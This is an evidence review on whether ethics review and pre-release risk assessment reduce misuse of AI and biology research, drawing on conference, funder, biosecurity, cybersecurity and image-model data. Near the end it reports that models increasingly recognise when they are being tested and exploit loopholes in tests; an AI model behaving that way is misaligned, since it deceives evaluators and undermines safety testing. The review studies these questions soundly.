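
The most detailed evidence comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. It publishes all submissions and their reviews, including rejected ones, so outsiders can see what reviewers objected to and how authors responded. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) covers 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026. Reviewers flagged 2,498 of these papers for ethics review, and the yearly number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026.

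Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers searched for later public versions to see what happened to these papers once the original reviewers no longer had any influence over them. They read 601 likely matches by hand and confirmed 446. For each confirmed match, they found the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions.

| What the authors changed | Papers | Share |
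|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible that related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as limitations or discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent, access or release | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as data, models or tests | 5 | 1% |

Only the last three rows, covering 76 papers (17 per cent), involve a change to the research itself. In these papers, the authors removed details that identified people, added safety tests, or changed who could get the data.

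To find out why so few authors did this, the researchers read the complete review histories of 25 papers and interviewed three authors. Usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. One author had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results almost unchanged. That author described review as closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change the research.

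Another author's team cut the part of the paper that reviewers had focused on and recruited 5,000 people for a further round of data labelling. These changes seem substantial, but the author called the main criticism a matter of presentation. Comparing two versions of a paper shows what changed, but not whether the flag caused the changes.

### How far to trust the 17 per cent

The figure may be too low, since it misses authors who abandoned a project because of a flag. The researchers found no confirmed later version for 1,411 of the 1,857 papers. Most of these probably disappeared for ordinary reasons or reappeared in a form the search didn't recognise. But if authors dropped even a tenth of them because of the flag, the share of known cases with a real change would be 37 per cent. The study also leaves out the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn. Reviewers still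 had power over their authors, who may have made more changes as a result.

The figure may also overstate the effect of flags, because some of the 76 teams would have made the same changes without one. Some flags are mistaken, and teams are then right to leave the research unchanged. The researchers recorded whether authors acted on a concern, but not whether it was justified.

The main difficulty is that most of these flags probably weren't about misuse. Of the 25 papers the researchers read closely, 4 raised concerns about harmful applications, 9 about fairness and discrimination, 6 about responsible research practice, and 6 about privacy, security and safety. The researchers chose the 25 for variety, so the proportions among all the flags may differ. They don't report separately how often papers flagged for misuse were changed. That rate could well be lower than 17 per cent, because an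 author can answer a privacy complaint by deleting names from a dataset, but a misuse complaint may be about the paper's purpose.

The interviews are thinner evidence still, since only 3 of the 25 authors whom the researchers invited replied.

With those reservations, 17 per cent can replace the invented 50 per cent for c in the middling case of the formula:

0.6 × 0.17 × 0.7 × (1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.043

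The system would then prevent about 4 per cent of misuse instead of 12.6 per cent. This is only an illustration, because the other three numbers are still invented and the 17 per cent comes from one conference's rejected papers, which raised all kinds of ethical concerns. Many of the changes included in that figure, such as getting consent from participants, wouldn't hinder a misuser. Still, if c is 17 per cent, even perfect screening and precautions could prevent no more than 17 per cent of misuse.

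### Making review a condition of funding

By the time a paper reaches a conference, the researchers have usually collected the data, built the system and run most of the experiments. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review intervenes earlier, before projects receive funding. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's first year, when it worked with a large Stanford AI institute that awards research grants.

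Applicants submit a statement of at least a page with their proposal. The statement describes the project's risks to society, the principles that researchers in the field should follow to reduce them, and how the project's design applies those principles. After the institute chooses the proposals it would like to fund, at least two members of a faculty panel, drawn from fields such as computer science, medicine and philosophy, read each one. They can approve it or ask for changes, and the institute doesn't release the grant until the review is complete. The panel can recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

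Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers began requiring them to describe the design and say what they would do about the risk.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. It asked for a further response on all 6 large grants and 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. On 26 of the 35 small grants, panellists raised an issue the applicants had not mentioned. Dual use came up in 10 of the applicants' statements and 8 of the panel's responses.

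Researchers from 23 projects answered a survey about the small grants, and 58 per cent said the review had influenced their project's design. In interviews, only 4 of 16 researchers could name a concrete change they had made. One was considering reorganising the whole project around privacy, and another had altered the team's approach to privacy and dual use. Six more expected an effect but were at too early a stage to say. Five saw no effect on the design, and the last said the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected.

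Four out of 16 is 25 per cent, which is not far above the ICLR figure. Leaving out the six early projects raises it to 40 per cent, but leaves only ten people. The two studies also measured different things, since Nishi and colleagues compared documents while the Stanford researchers described their own work. People who have just received a grant may be generous about the review that came with it, and some had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. Bernstein and colleagues designed the review themselves, but had people from outside its faculty conduct the interviews. They acknowledge that they did not measure participants' attitudes beforehand.

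The two published cases closest to misuse show that a panel may require little of researchers. One team planned to build models that interpret satellite and aerial images. It recognised that authoritarian states might use them for surveillance, but argued that such states already had the data to build their own. The panel replied that this relied on an assumption and that naming a malicious use has no force by itself, but it didn't require an answer. The other team wanted to detect stress in people at work, which an oppressive employer could abuse. The panel asked for specific design features. After a meeting, the team explained how it would protect the data and promised to discuss the privacy features and their importance in all its papers. The panel accepted this, although the promise only affected what the papers would say.

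Some of the benefit may come before the panel reads anything. One engineer said that the team spent two hours thinking up bad ways to use its technology because it feared embarrassment. Writing a statement for a conference could prompt the same exercise, but a team that does it at the proposal stage can still change the experiment.

### Ethics advisers at NeurIPS

Conferences do have considerable power over which papers they present. In 2020, reviewers at NeurIPS could flag papers for ethical concerns, and organisers sent those with strong technical reviews to a group of ethics advisers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that the advisers saw 13 papers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their impact statements or removed problematic datasets.

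The conference therefore imposed some consequence on 11 of 13 papers, or 85 per cent. But there is no breakdown of how many of the seven had to remove a dataset, which changes what the public gets, and how many only had to revise an impact statement, which may change only the wording. If all seven only revised their statements, that leaves four rejections, or 31 per cent of the papers. Even a rejection may be temporary, because researchers can submit the same paper elsewhere to reviewers who don't know about the objection.

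The 13 papers were also a small, selected group from a conference that accepted 1,898 papers that year. We should expect advisers who see only strong papers with a visible problem to act on most of them. The next year, NeurIPS rejected only one paper on ethical grounds.

### The bird-flu papers

Biology has a longer record, and in its best-known case the review came very late. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers often use ferrets as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't spread from person to person.

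US officials asked the government's biosecurity advisory board, the NSABB, what should happen to the two papers. The board had no legal power over publication. It first recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers without details that could help someone misuse the research (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other scientists agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

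The board met again in late March 2012 and reversed its advice. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* reports that the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's, which it said still needed some revisions. An official statement, reproduced in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012), says the board had considered clearer manuscripts, the views of flu experts, unpublished data on the spread of the disease and security information. Kawaoka thought the board changed its advice because it better understood the public-health implications. His team had explained that viruses already circulating needed very few mutations to spread through the air between ferrets, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu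 Studies*.

This argument supports both sides. If bird flu in nature is only a few mutations away from becoming such a virus, the people who monitor it need to know which mutations to look for. But someone who wanted to misuse the research would also need to make only a few changes. Six members of the board evidently remained unconvinced about Fouchier's paper.

Both papers appeared in full in 2012. By the standard applied to the ICLR papers, the review mainly changed their wording and delayed publication by several months. The experiments were already finished, so the review could not have changed their design. An assessment that ends in full publication can still be a good one. If the board was right the second time, following its first recommendation would have withheld useful information.

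The dispute had more effect on later research. It led to the voluntary halt, and in 2013 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) began requiring a special review before funding similar H5N1 experiments.

### The funding pause and the four reviews that followed

In October 2014, after federal laboratories mishandled anthrax, smallpox and bird-flu samples, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious in mammals. The immediate concern was accidents, but the pause is useful evidence of what a funder can do.

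The National Institutes of Health (NIH) first identified 18 existing projects that the 2014 pause on funding gain-of-function research might affect. It stopped work under contracts and asked researchers with grants to pause voluntarily, according to HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014). Officials could make exceptions for work urgently needed for public health or national security. NIH's director later said 21 projects were affected and 10 received exceptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. So about half of the projects continued or resumed before the pause ended. HHS had planned a 12-month process but did not lift the pause until December 2017.

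HHS replaced it with the P3CO framework, which required review of individual projects expected to create an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. A group above the funding agency examined each project's risks, benefits and alternatives. The agency couldn't fund a project the group rejected, and it didn't have to fund one the group approved. The HHS record lists every project the group reviewed.

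| Sent for review | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 2018 (two projects) | Funded, with changes to lower the risks and raise the benefits written into the terms of the grants |
| 2019 | Funded without the part that would have created enhanced pathogens |
| 2024 | Not funded |

The experiments themselves changed in all four projects. The two projects from 2018 had already lost time to the pause, while their money went to other research, and could restart the paused work only in 2019.

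But four reviews in seven years is very few, and Epstein says the number surprised people who had helped write the policy. In the survey by Gillum and colleagues, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions conducted research that might generate such pathogens. Some of them probably shared an employer, and some may have misunderstood the definition. Unless this explains the gap between 63 and four, most of this research was never reaching the reviewers.

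A strong review that covers few projects may therefore prevent as little as a weak one that covers many. If, hypothetically, 40 projects had deserved review, the framework would have flagged a tenth of them and led to changes in all of those. With the same values for m and r as before, the result is 0.1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 4.2 per cent, almost the same as for ICLR.

The framework also covered only federally funded research, so a team that was refused could look for private or foreign money.

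Funders can also set a condition for stopping research instead of refusing it at the outset. The National Institutes of Health decided that a grant for coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology fell outside both the pause and the framework, but still required the work to stop if any of the combined viruses grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. The researchers could observe when a virus crossed this threshold, but the agency depended on them to report it.

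### Strong powers used badly

In 2025 the government showed it could stop research much faster. After an executive order in May on dangerous gain-of-function research, NIH (2025) announced that it would end or suspend funding for projects that met the order's definition and would accept no requests for exceptions. NIH gave researchers until 30 June to check their own work. In July it suspended about 40 projects.

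Reason (2025) reported that even some critics of gain-of-function research objected to the list because it included bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public. At least 22 of the suspended awards funded tuberculosis research, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for better treatment of the disease. Most of these studies used common techniques to learn how the bacterium resists drugs or survives treatment, and some were meant to weaken it. The group also cites a *Washington Post* report that a senior official overruled the agency's experts to add nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the experts considered safe.

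Treatment Action Group has an obvious interest in this research, but the objection from opponents of gain-of-function work is harder to dismiss. Counting changed projects would make the 2025 suspensions look ten times as effective as the P3CO reviews, but it would not show whether the government had stopped the right projects. The July 2026 policy at least reintroduced case-by-case review for work that might be dangerous.

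### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

AI companies can change a release more easily than a conference can, because they make the release decision themselves. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used for earlier models. It had already committed in its published safety policy to do this for a model that could substantially help people with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

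Tests had ruled out this ability in earlier models. Anthropic's tests of Opus 4 didn't establish that it had the ability, but they couldn't rule it out. The company therefore added filters for dangerous requests about such weapons and strengthened protection against theft of the model's weights. It released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day without the extra safeguards.

Under Anthropic's rule, uncertainty led to more protection, whereas it usually favours release because the team wants to publish and the critic has to prove the danger. The rule also meant that nobody had to persuade the company to adopt a new principle a few days before launch. The decision affected what customers could do with the model, and the later decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview also had practical effects.

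This is still the company's own account of a rule it wrote and tests it ran. The company had been developing the filters for some time and might have used them anyway. It also failed to apply them to its contractor platforms for almost a year after the launch.

### Timing, power and follow-through

The cases differ in when the review took place and what the reviewers could do.

| Review | Timing | Power over the project | Evidence of change |
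|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR flags | After the research | Ends when the paper is rejected | 17% of traced resubmissions |
| NeurIPS advisers, 2020 | After the research | Can keep a paper out of the conference | Consequences for 11 of 13 papers, some perhaps only for wording |
| Bird-flu board | After the research | Advice only | A delay and revised text |
| Stanford's review | Before funding | Grant withheld until the review is complete | 4 of 16 researchers named a concrete change |
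| P3CO reviews | Before funding, or before it resumed | A refusal prevents federal funding | All 4 projects |
| Anthropic's tests | Before release | The company's own rule | Stronger safeguards on one model |

The power to withhold money or a place at a conference seems to matter most. Researchers made changes when someone had that power, and the ICLR authors often dropped their concessions as soon as no one did. Timing affects which changes are possible. The NeurIPS advisers could have a dataset removed, but only a review before the work starts can prevent anyone from collecting the data.

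Early review with funding at stake can still achieve little if researchers don't know what to look for. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a British funder asked nanoscience applicants to list the possible environmental, health and social impacts of their work. Very few mentioned environmental impacts, and none mentioned future social impacts. Most wrote about minor matters like laboratory safety, and in interviews they said they had lacked guidance. Those who considered larger impacts had brought in specialists from other fields.

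The evidence for follow-through is weaker. The ICLR concessions and Anthropic's missing filters show what can happen without it, but no study compares projects that received later checks with projects that didn't. Stanford's plan to re-examine projects every year through their grant reports would be a first step.

None of this is strong evidence of cause and effect. There are only a few cases, and people wrote about them partly because something notable happened. The most powerful reviewers also tended to see the most worrying projects, which would have been more likely to change under any system. Early reviews often have power over funding too, so it's hard to separate the effect of timing from the effect of that power. It's reasonable to prefer a review that can withhold something the researchers want, but not to expect any particular improvement in c.

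Conferences could test part of this cheaply. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper, so that an independent reviewer can check whether the concern remains. Conferences could apply this rule to a randomly chosen half of flagged papers. If 17 per cent of authors normally change their research, the test would need about 265 resubmissions in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 27 per cent. ICLR flagged 1,100 papers in 2026, so a few large conferences together could probably collect that many resubmissions within a year or two.

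## Judging whether harmful use falls

A safer release reduces harm only if it stops some misusers and they don't get the same help elsewhere. These are the last two factors in the formula for partial protection, m and 1 − r. Researchers can estimate c by comparing two versions of a paper, but m and 1 − r are harder to measure because no one records the attacks that people abandon.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

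The worst kinds of misuse are so rare that the number of incidents will usually be zero whatever developers do. Common kinds are easier to study, but the people responsible hide them. Someone who makes a fake sexual image of a classmate on a home computer leaves no public trace unless the image spreads. Bengio and colleagues describe AI-assisted scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images as well documented, but say that systematic data on how common and severe they are is still limited.

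The number of reports can also rise faster than the harm. The CyberTipline, a US hotline for reports of child sexual exploitation, received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024 (cited in Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, *Video Deepfake Abuse*, 2025). Abuse almost certainly grew, but companies may also have looked harder for it.

Careful developers differ from careless ones in many ways, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of risk assessment by comparing them. In April 2022 OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2, which ran on OpenAI's own computers, with filtered training data, blocked requests and registered users. Four months later Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion with a filter that users could switch off. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make intimate images of real individuals,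 while modified versions of Stable Diffusion became leading tools for making such images. This contrast can't show which of OpenAI's precautions mattered, or whether an assessment led to any of them.

People who misuse AI also combine tools. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* describes University of Cambridge research from July 2026 on Boko Haram militants, who used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, partly for work on weapons. If one of the five companies had closed the group's accounts, its own count of misuse would have fallen even if the militants had kept using the other four tools.

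### What a quiet period proves

Suppose each of n independent trials, such as years, has the same chance p of an attack. The chance of seeing no attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. If none are seen, the largest p still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 0.05. This p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Years without an attack | Highest plausible yearly chance | Rule of three |
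|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The approximation is rough for small n, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Five years without an attack are compatible with a yearly chance of almost one in two. The median expert forecast for a large human-caused epidemic is 0.3 per cent a year, and ruling out a higher chance than that would take about a thousand years without one. Showing that assessment had lowered the chance below that level would take even longer.

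The rule is less reliable in real conditions because the chance of an attack changes as models improve and observers miss some attacks. Years without an attack when models were weak are little evidence about the next year with strong ones. If observers would notice only a share d of attacks, the limit becomes 3/(n × d). A company that finds no misuse in a million randomly chosen requests can put the rate below 3 per million if its reviewers catch all misuse, but only below 30 per million if they catch a tenth of it.

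The same arithmetic applies to critics of assessment. If a developer skips assessment and sees no attack for five years, that doesn't show the assessment was unnecessary.

### Following up after release

A developer can still learn a good deal by watching for smaller, more frequent events. How much it learns depends on whether it hosts the model.

| Follow-up | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
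| Monitor use | Look for suspicious requests and accounts | Impossible on other people's computers |
| Collect incident reports | Match a report to an account and its requests | Collect reports, but rarely confirm which model someone used |
| Track modified copies | Control who may modify the model | Count the copies that people post in public |
| Compare forecast with outcome | Use requests, closed accounts and incidents | Use public copies, incidents and new tests |
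| Change access | Restrict or withdraw the model | Change only later releases |

A company's monitoring can reveal trends that outsiders could not see. In a study of people who used its models for cyber operations, Anthropic rated 33 per cent as medium or high risk in the first half of the study period and 56 per cent in the second. These percentages cover only the users Anthropic identified. Better detection could have raised the figure, and people who moved to another model aren't counted.

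Hosting a model helps reduce misuse only if the host acts on the misuse it sees. Kamachee and colleagues note that in late December 2025, people used the image-editing feature of xAI's hosted model Grok to make up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour.

Once a model's weights are open, the developer can't cut off users by closing their accounts or find out how many copies exist. It can still search public sites for modified versions, ask those sites to remove the worst ones, and repeat its original tests when better tools appear.

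Forecasts can be checked against outcomes only if they can turn out wrong. The university group with the protein-design model could write, "There is a 10 per cent chance that within a year someone will post a version retrained on human viruses." Whether that one event happens is little evidence of the forecast's accuracy. But if a funder collects 20 independent forecasts of 10 per cent, it should expect about two of the events to happen. If six happen, the groups are probably underestimating the risk, since accurate forecasts would produce six or more only about 1 per cent of the time. Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically, so few funders could make this comparison today.

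The group should also decide in advance how it will respond to each condition that would reopen the assessment. If it hosts the model, for example, it might respond to two attempts in a month to redesign a human virus by requiring identification from everyone who uses that function. Someone has to be responsible for checking whether these conditions have been met, even after the grant ends, or they will have no effect.

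### Attacks before and after a flaw becomes public

Computer security offers some of the best measurements, because researchers can set up decoy computers, called honeypots, that have no legitimate visitors. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used 14 honeypots to record attacks on 328 randomly chosen software flaws during nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. In each period, a flaw was secret, public without a patch, or public with one.

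In their simplest comparison, publishing a flaw appears to have added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and releasing a repair for a public flaw appears to have removed 0.48. Both figures appear to contain a sign error. Attacks on public flaws without a repair fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day between two of the periods, but the calculation counts this as a rise of 1.96. With the sign corrected, publishing adds about 0.25 attacks a day and the repair has almost no effect.

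In a second analysis, which adjusts for lasting differences between flaws, publication is associated with 0.11 more attacks per day and the repair with 0.17 more. Arora and colleagues suggest that attackers use what they learn from a repair against people who haven't installed it. When a flaw and its repair were released together, the first attack came an average of 16 days later, compared with 40 days for flaws published without a repair. But in a third analysis, which adjusts for the time since publication, repairing a known flaw reduced attacks overall.

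All three analyses suggest that publication increases attacks, at least at first, but they differ on how much and whether repairs help. Only 44 of the 328 flaws were attacked, so a few flaws had a large influence on the results. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation, which may be the most damaging kind.

Much larger jumps can occur. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) describes how Bilge and Dumitras used data from 11 million computers to find 18 flaws that attackers were exploiting before anyone disclosed them. In the extreme case, the volume of attacks rose by 100,000 times after disclosure. But the hidden attacks had already lasted 312 days on average, so secrecy hadn't protected everyone.

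The most useful comparison for someone choosing a form of release is between full and limited disclosure. A study of this choice, summarised in course notes from Temple University, found that full disclosure led to earlier attacks on more targets but didn't change the total volume of attacks. Withholding details therefore seems to have delayed attacks without reducing their number.

### A restricted release to defenders

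Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview first, which allowed a more recent test. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studies 13 large American organisations with early access. It compares them mainly with Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude, and also with 26 large firms from other countries that weren't members at the launch.

The 13 organisations more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms. This is better evidence that the model helped defenders find flaws than was available in June, when Epoch AI judged that advantage unclear. Suppliers also took no longer than before to repair reported flaws.

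The number of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited didn't change detectably after the launch, so these figures don't show a fall in misuse. Before and after the launch, the 13 organisations disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4 per cent, because the organisations disclosed many more flaws that attackers weren't using.

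Attacks are rare enough that the data can rule out a doubling but not a moderate rise or fall. Some benefits may take longer to appear, because attackers had probably prepared many of the attacks seen in 2026 before the launch. The study also can't show what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April. The restriction may have prevented a rise in attacks that no comparison between these firms would reveal.

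Mosk also measured substitution, though among 7,237 outside researchers who look for flaws legitimately, many of whom earn rewards for reporting them. After the launch, those who had worked only on the 13 organisations' software reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in it, and about two and a half times as many in software from other non-Chinese suppliers. Anyone studying only the 13 organisations would have mistaken this shift for a decline. Mosk could follow the researchers because they put their names to their work, which misusers rarely do.

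### Image models with and without filtered data

Image generators provide the closest thing to a comparison between safer and less safe releases. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 1.x, released from August 2022, on web images that included a lot of adult material. It filtered out adult images for version 2.0, released that November. Users complained, and the company didn't say whether it had filtered the data for the next major version, SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai, a popular site for sharing modified image models, for explicit material linked to each version.

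| Version | Adult images in training data | Search results for explicit images | Modified models tagged explicit | Explicit models per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Largely unfiltered | More than 179,000 | 37,075 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Filtered | 128 | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL | Not stated | At least 300,000 | 19,015 | 69 |

The filtered version, 2.x, had 99.5 per cent fewer explicit modified models than version 1.x. But the ratios in the last column imply that it had only about 930 modified models of other kinds, compared with about 76,000 for version 1.x, so hardly anyone on Civitai was building on it for any purpose. Relative to other modified models, explicit ones fell by about 60 per cent. This is a fairer estimate of the filter's effect if people avoided version 2.x for unrelated reasons, but it is too low if they avoided it because of the filter. Both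 were probably true, since users also complained that version 2.x was bad at depicting celebrities and imitating artists.

Even the larger figure doesn't show that abuse fell. People who wanted explicit images could keep using version 1.x, and many later switched to SDXL. Most of the search results also may not involve abuse, because explicit images can show imaginary people or consenting adults. Kamachee and colleagues use explicit material as a proxy for abusive material, which is much harder to count.

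A developer's statement that it filtered its training data is weak evidence by itself. Alibaba reported filtering inappropriate content from the training data for its video model Wan 2.1. Among ten popular families of open video models, the Wan family still accounted for 62 per cent of search results for explicit models on Civitai and a site that archives its models, compared with 41 per cent of results for other models. Alibaba described its filter in a single sentence, so outsiders can't tell whether it was too weak or users trained the missing material back in.

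### Counting modified copies

Counting modified copies is one of the few ways to follow up on open weights. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models on Civitai tagged "Celebrity", which generally means they generate images of a particular real person. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of about 2,000 such models examined more closely on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96 per cent depicted women. Making one can take as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

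These are counts of tools, not victims, and one download may lead to no images or to thousands. Nobody outside private groups can count the models shared in them. Only 14.5 per cent of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy", but Civitai bans sexual images of real people, so creators had a reason to hide what their models were for.

The trend over time is more informative than the total. Uploads of models that depict celebrities jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a new open image model. By December, 44 per cent of the small add-on models uploaded to Civitai for Flux depicted identifiable people. If the company had forecast this kind of misuse before release, it could have checked the forecast within months.

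Such counts can also show whether users switch to another source. In May 2025 Civitai banned models that recreate real people. Kamachee and colleagues describe how users saved more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed for nearly five months despite removal requests. The number saved was about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted, so the ban may have made many models harder to find. But users may well have saved the most popular models first, and a few popular models could account for much of the harm.

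### Attackers with cheap open models

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that attacks by people using AI agents had increased markedly since September. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the attackers combined automated hacking software with cheap, effective open models, or bought access to models from illicit resellers. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* adds that the increase coincided with the appearance of free tools for automated security testing. The attackers were finding old weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords, much faster, rather than exploiting new flaws.

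This is good evidence that substitution happens. Resale is a particular problem for tiered access, which relies on the approved person being the one who uses the model. States use open models too. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers have been adapting and retraining them instead of building their own.

An earlier NCSC assessment of the threat up to 2027 had called it "almost certain" that most groups other than the most capable would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. The forecast was right, but it was so broad that it was very unlikely to be wrong.

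The November report isn't enough to judge whether pre-release assessment works. The published accounts don't include how many attackers used each kind of model, whether the developers had assessed those models, or how many would-be attackers gave up. Assessment may have had no effect, or it may have prevented a larger increase. Guessing passwords doesn't require the strongest models, so attackers could easily switch to another model. They might find it harder to replace a model that discovers new flaws.

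The NCSC's records could become more useful with time. In the year to August 2026, just before the increase, it received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks and gave support in 337 cases, 80 of which were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Next year's totals will show whether serious incidents increased as well as attempts, provided that the definitions stay the same. If investigators also recorded which model the attackers used, when known, researchers could begin to estimate how often attackers switch models.

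### What experts thought in 2024

Experts were fairly confident about assessment before most of this evidence existed. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 precautions. Depending on the type of risk, 70 to 86 per cent agreed that assessing a model before deployment would effectively reduce that risk. Agreement was slightly higher for incident reporting and sharing security information, at 70 to 91 per cent.

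The experts surveyed were judging assessment under good conditions, where the law requires each precaution, developers carry it out well and competent regulators oversee it. Only about 8 per cent of them, or six people, worked in industry, where they might have seen how assessments go wrong under pressure to release. The survey is reasonable evidence that informed people think assessment can work. It deserves less weight than even a flawed count of attacks or modified models, because the experts had few such counts to base their opinions on.

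Some later developments make the survey look optimistic. California has created a legal duty, but Anthropic's missing filters and the many ICLR papers resubmitted with the research unchanged show that good execution is hard. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before deployment has also become harder, because models more often recognise that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. An assessment could therefore miss a dangerous ability even if the developer does everything the survey assumed.

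In biology, even direct tests, such as those of the repaired DNA-screening software, don't measure actual harm. Researchers can't ethically test the whole route from a model's advice to a working weapon, as Steph Guerra of RAND told The Irish Times. Studies of whether assessment reduces misuse will have to start with more common harms.

### Two feasible studies

Researchers could compare pairs of open image or video models of similar quality, size and release date, where only one developer in each pair had assessed misuse before release. People who didn't know which models had been assessed would classify the modified copies posted in the year after release. They would classify them by name and description, as Hawkins and colleagues did, without generating any images.

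The main outcome would be the number of copies apparently made for non-consensual sexual images. The researchers should also count copies made for harmless purposes, such as drawing landscapes. If the assessed models had fewer of both, they were probably just less popular. To check whether misuse had moved to other models, the researchers would track the total number of abusive copies of all models, including those outside the study.

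If the models in a pair typically differ by a factor of four for reasons unrelated to assessment, the study would need about 32 pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halving. Kamachee and colleagues found only ten widely used families of open video models, so the researchers would have to include image models and several years of releases. They would also need developers to say what they had assessed, but when Kamachee and colleagues asked all ten developers about their safeguards, only one replied, briefly.

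Matching can't remove every difference between careful and careless developers. Introducing a review rule in stages would come closer to a fair test, because chance would decide which developers faced the rule first. For example, a large code-hosting site could require a misuse review before anyone publishes an AI hacking tool. It could start with one category, such as tools that attack websites, and add another every three months in random order. Staggering would also be practical, because the site probably couldn't hire enough reviewers to cover every category at once.

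Researchers would run honeypots throughout and count attacks per decoy per day in each category. If the rule works, attacks should fall, or rise more slowly, in the categories that already have it. The total across all categories would show whether attackers had just switched targets, for example from websites to office networks. Honeypots suit this study because they record many attempts, whereas successful attacks on real companies are too rare to reveal a moderate change.

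The study would need more than a handful of categories. Four categories have only 24 possible orders, so a perfect match between the timing of the rule and the fall in attacks would happen by luck about 4 per cent of the time. Six categories have 720 possible orders. The share of attackers' tools that comes from the site matters even more. If it were only a tenth, a rule that halved the misuse of those tools would reduce attacks by at most 5 per cent, and probably less because attackers could switch to other tools. The researchers would have to find out where attackers get their tools before deciding whether the trial was worth running.
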